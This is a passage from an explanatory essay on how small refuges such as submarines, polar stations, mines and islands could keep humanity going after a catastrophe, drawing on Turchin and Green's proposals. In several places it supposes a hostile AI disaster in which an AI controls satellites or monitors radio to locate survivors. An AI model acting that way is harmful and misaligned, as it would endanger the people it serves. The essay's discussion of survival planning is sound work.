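where $\alpha$ is how far the typical copy falls short and $\beta$ is how much copies vary. A skill with a ratio $\alpha/\beta$ of 4 needs only 31 people, one with a ratio of 6 needs about 230, and one with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,700. A submarine crew might therefore keep making fish traps but lose the art of building an ocean-going boat.

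Critics doubt this account. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited their way of life and that they may have had better things to eat than fish. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued that archaeology and studies of living peoples do not support a general link between population size and complex technology. They also questioned whether learners pick out the best expert to copy. The Tasmanians lived on their island for thousands of years with the tools they had.

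In the early 19th century, an epidemic among the Inughuit of north-west Greenland, who probably numbered no more than 200, seems to have killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors went without both for about 40 years, until migrants from Baffin Island taught them how to make them again. A refuge could lose skills in the same way if only one person knows how to deliver babies or repair the reactor. Written instructions, which the Inughuit lacked, would help, but nobody learns to set a bone or forge a blade well from a book alone.

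Survivors in the four settings would have very different skills. A submarine has electricians, machinists, navigators, cooks and medical staff who are used to working as a team, but few will have grown food, and they carry no seeds. Polar stations have mechanics, carpenters, scientists and a doctor. Their staff could probably keep vehicles running for years, but would have to leave Antarctica before they could farm. At least 11 children have been born at Argentine and Chilean bases there, so the cold itself does not prevent family life. Mines have explosives, heavy machinery and people who can recognize ore, though turning ore into metal usually happens elsewhere. Some mine workers in northern Canada come from Indigenous communities and know how to hunt and travel on the land.

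Tristan's islanders are the best prepared of these small groups to raise another generation. They can farm, fish, build boats and repair houses, but they buy their engines and metal tools. The Sentinelese survive without outside help, but they have no reason to rebuild a civilization they have refused to join. Turchin and Green warn that Arctic peoples who come to depend on rifles and motor boats may lose the skills they would need to survive on their own.

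Of these refuges, only large islands such as New Zealand and Iceland combine farmers, engineers, doctors and universities. Turchin and Green think New Zealand's people could repopulate the Earth in several centuries. Five million people growing by 1 per cent a year would reach eight billion in about 740 years, or in half that time at 2 per cent. Turchin and Green fear that survivors on the continents might live by looting, since scavenging metal is easier than making it, and pass on this way of life until nothing was left to take. An island out of the looters' reach could keep its schools open and later lead the recovery.

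### Pairing a submarine with an island

Turchin and Green propose giving each refuge submarine its own "port island" with docks, stores and fertile land to grow food. The crew would wait underwater for the worst to pass, then settle ashore. The submarine would then supply electricity, serve as a shelter if conditions worsened, and carry people to other survivors.

Connecting a submarine to an island refuge would make up for the main weakness of each. A floating reactor can power a settlement. The American reactor barge Sturgis supplied electricity to the Panama Canal Zone from 1968 to the mid-1970s. A missile submarine's generators produce several megawatts. Growing all of one person's food under lamps takes around 8 kilowatts, so 155 people would need about 1.2 megawatts, which the submarine could provide. But the island would need thousands of square metres of lamps and shelves installed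 beforehand, along with cables and transformers to connect them to the submarine.

The submarine would not supply electricity for generations, because the crew could not dock it for repairs and seawater would keep corroding it at its mooring. If it worked for five to ten years, the first children born ashore would still be far too young to run a reactor when it stopped. The colony would have to use those years to clear fields, build houses and learn to live without the submarine's electricity. Kerguelen has no trees for building boats, so a crew there would also need to decide whether to move somewhere larger while the submarine still worked.

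In their submarine paper, Turchin and Green recommend an uninhabited island, but in their later island paper they prefer one with a small permanent population, because an empty island lacks infrastructure. The later advice is better. If Tristan had 30 men and 30 women young enough to have children, its effective population size would be 60. Adding a submarine crew of 135 men and 20 women would raise that to about 150, and the islanders could teach the crew to grow potatoes. Feeding everyone would take about 30 hectares of potatoes instead of 18.

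The islanders of Tristan da Cunha might reasonably refuse to take in a submarine's crew. The newcomers would increase the population by two-thirds, nearly all of them would be young men, and they would arrive with nuclear weapons. The island's harbour is also far too small for a missile submarine. The islanders would be more likely to accept a crew under an agreement made before any catastrophe, on terms they had chosen.

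Turchin and Green estimate that a fleet of ten purpose-built refuge submarines would cost about $100 billion, and that adding port islands would bring the total to $200 billion. Storing seeds, hand tools, books and medicine on an island that navies already visit would cost a tiny fraction of that, and an ordinary missile submarine could use these supplies. In either case, the crew would lose its greatest advantage, concealment, on arrival, because a submarine in harbour is easy to see from above. The plan therefore suits a limited AI disaster much better than one in which an AI still controls satellites.

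### Finding other survivors

Several groups that are too small on their own could be large enough together. Three crews with 20 women each would have a combined effective population size of about 210, compared with 70 for one crew. Hanson thinks 100 people living close together might save humanity, but that it could take many thousands if they were scattered and unable to meet.

After a limited AI disaster, survivors could call for help by radio. An amateur operator with a 100-watt transmitter can reach other continents in good conditions, and stations, ships and many islands have suitable equipment. The main danger would be infection. Groups could talk for months before meeting and quarantine newcomers for longer than the disease takes to cause symptoms.

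If an AI was still listening, any transmission could give away the sender's position, but the refuges could not make contact unless one of them transmitted. A submarine has the best chance of doing this safely, because it can transmit far from its refuge and then dive. Encryption would hide what a message said but not where it came from. A polar station's winter crew or an island village would not have the navy's codes, so the AI could also read any message they could read.

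Groups could meet without using radio if they agreed in advance on a place and a date, such as a certain bay on the first of January each year. They would have to keep the plan only on paper and tell the people who needed it before the catastrophe. No navy or polar programme is known to have made such an arrangement with the others.

Conservation geneticists commonly treat one to ten migrants per generation as enough to keep separate populations from drifting too far apart genetically, so colonies of survivors might need only one voyage between them every 25 years. Skills are harder to share on that schedule. A colony whose only doctor died the year after the boat left would have to wait another 24 years for a replacement.
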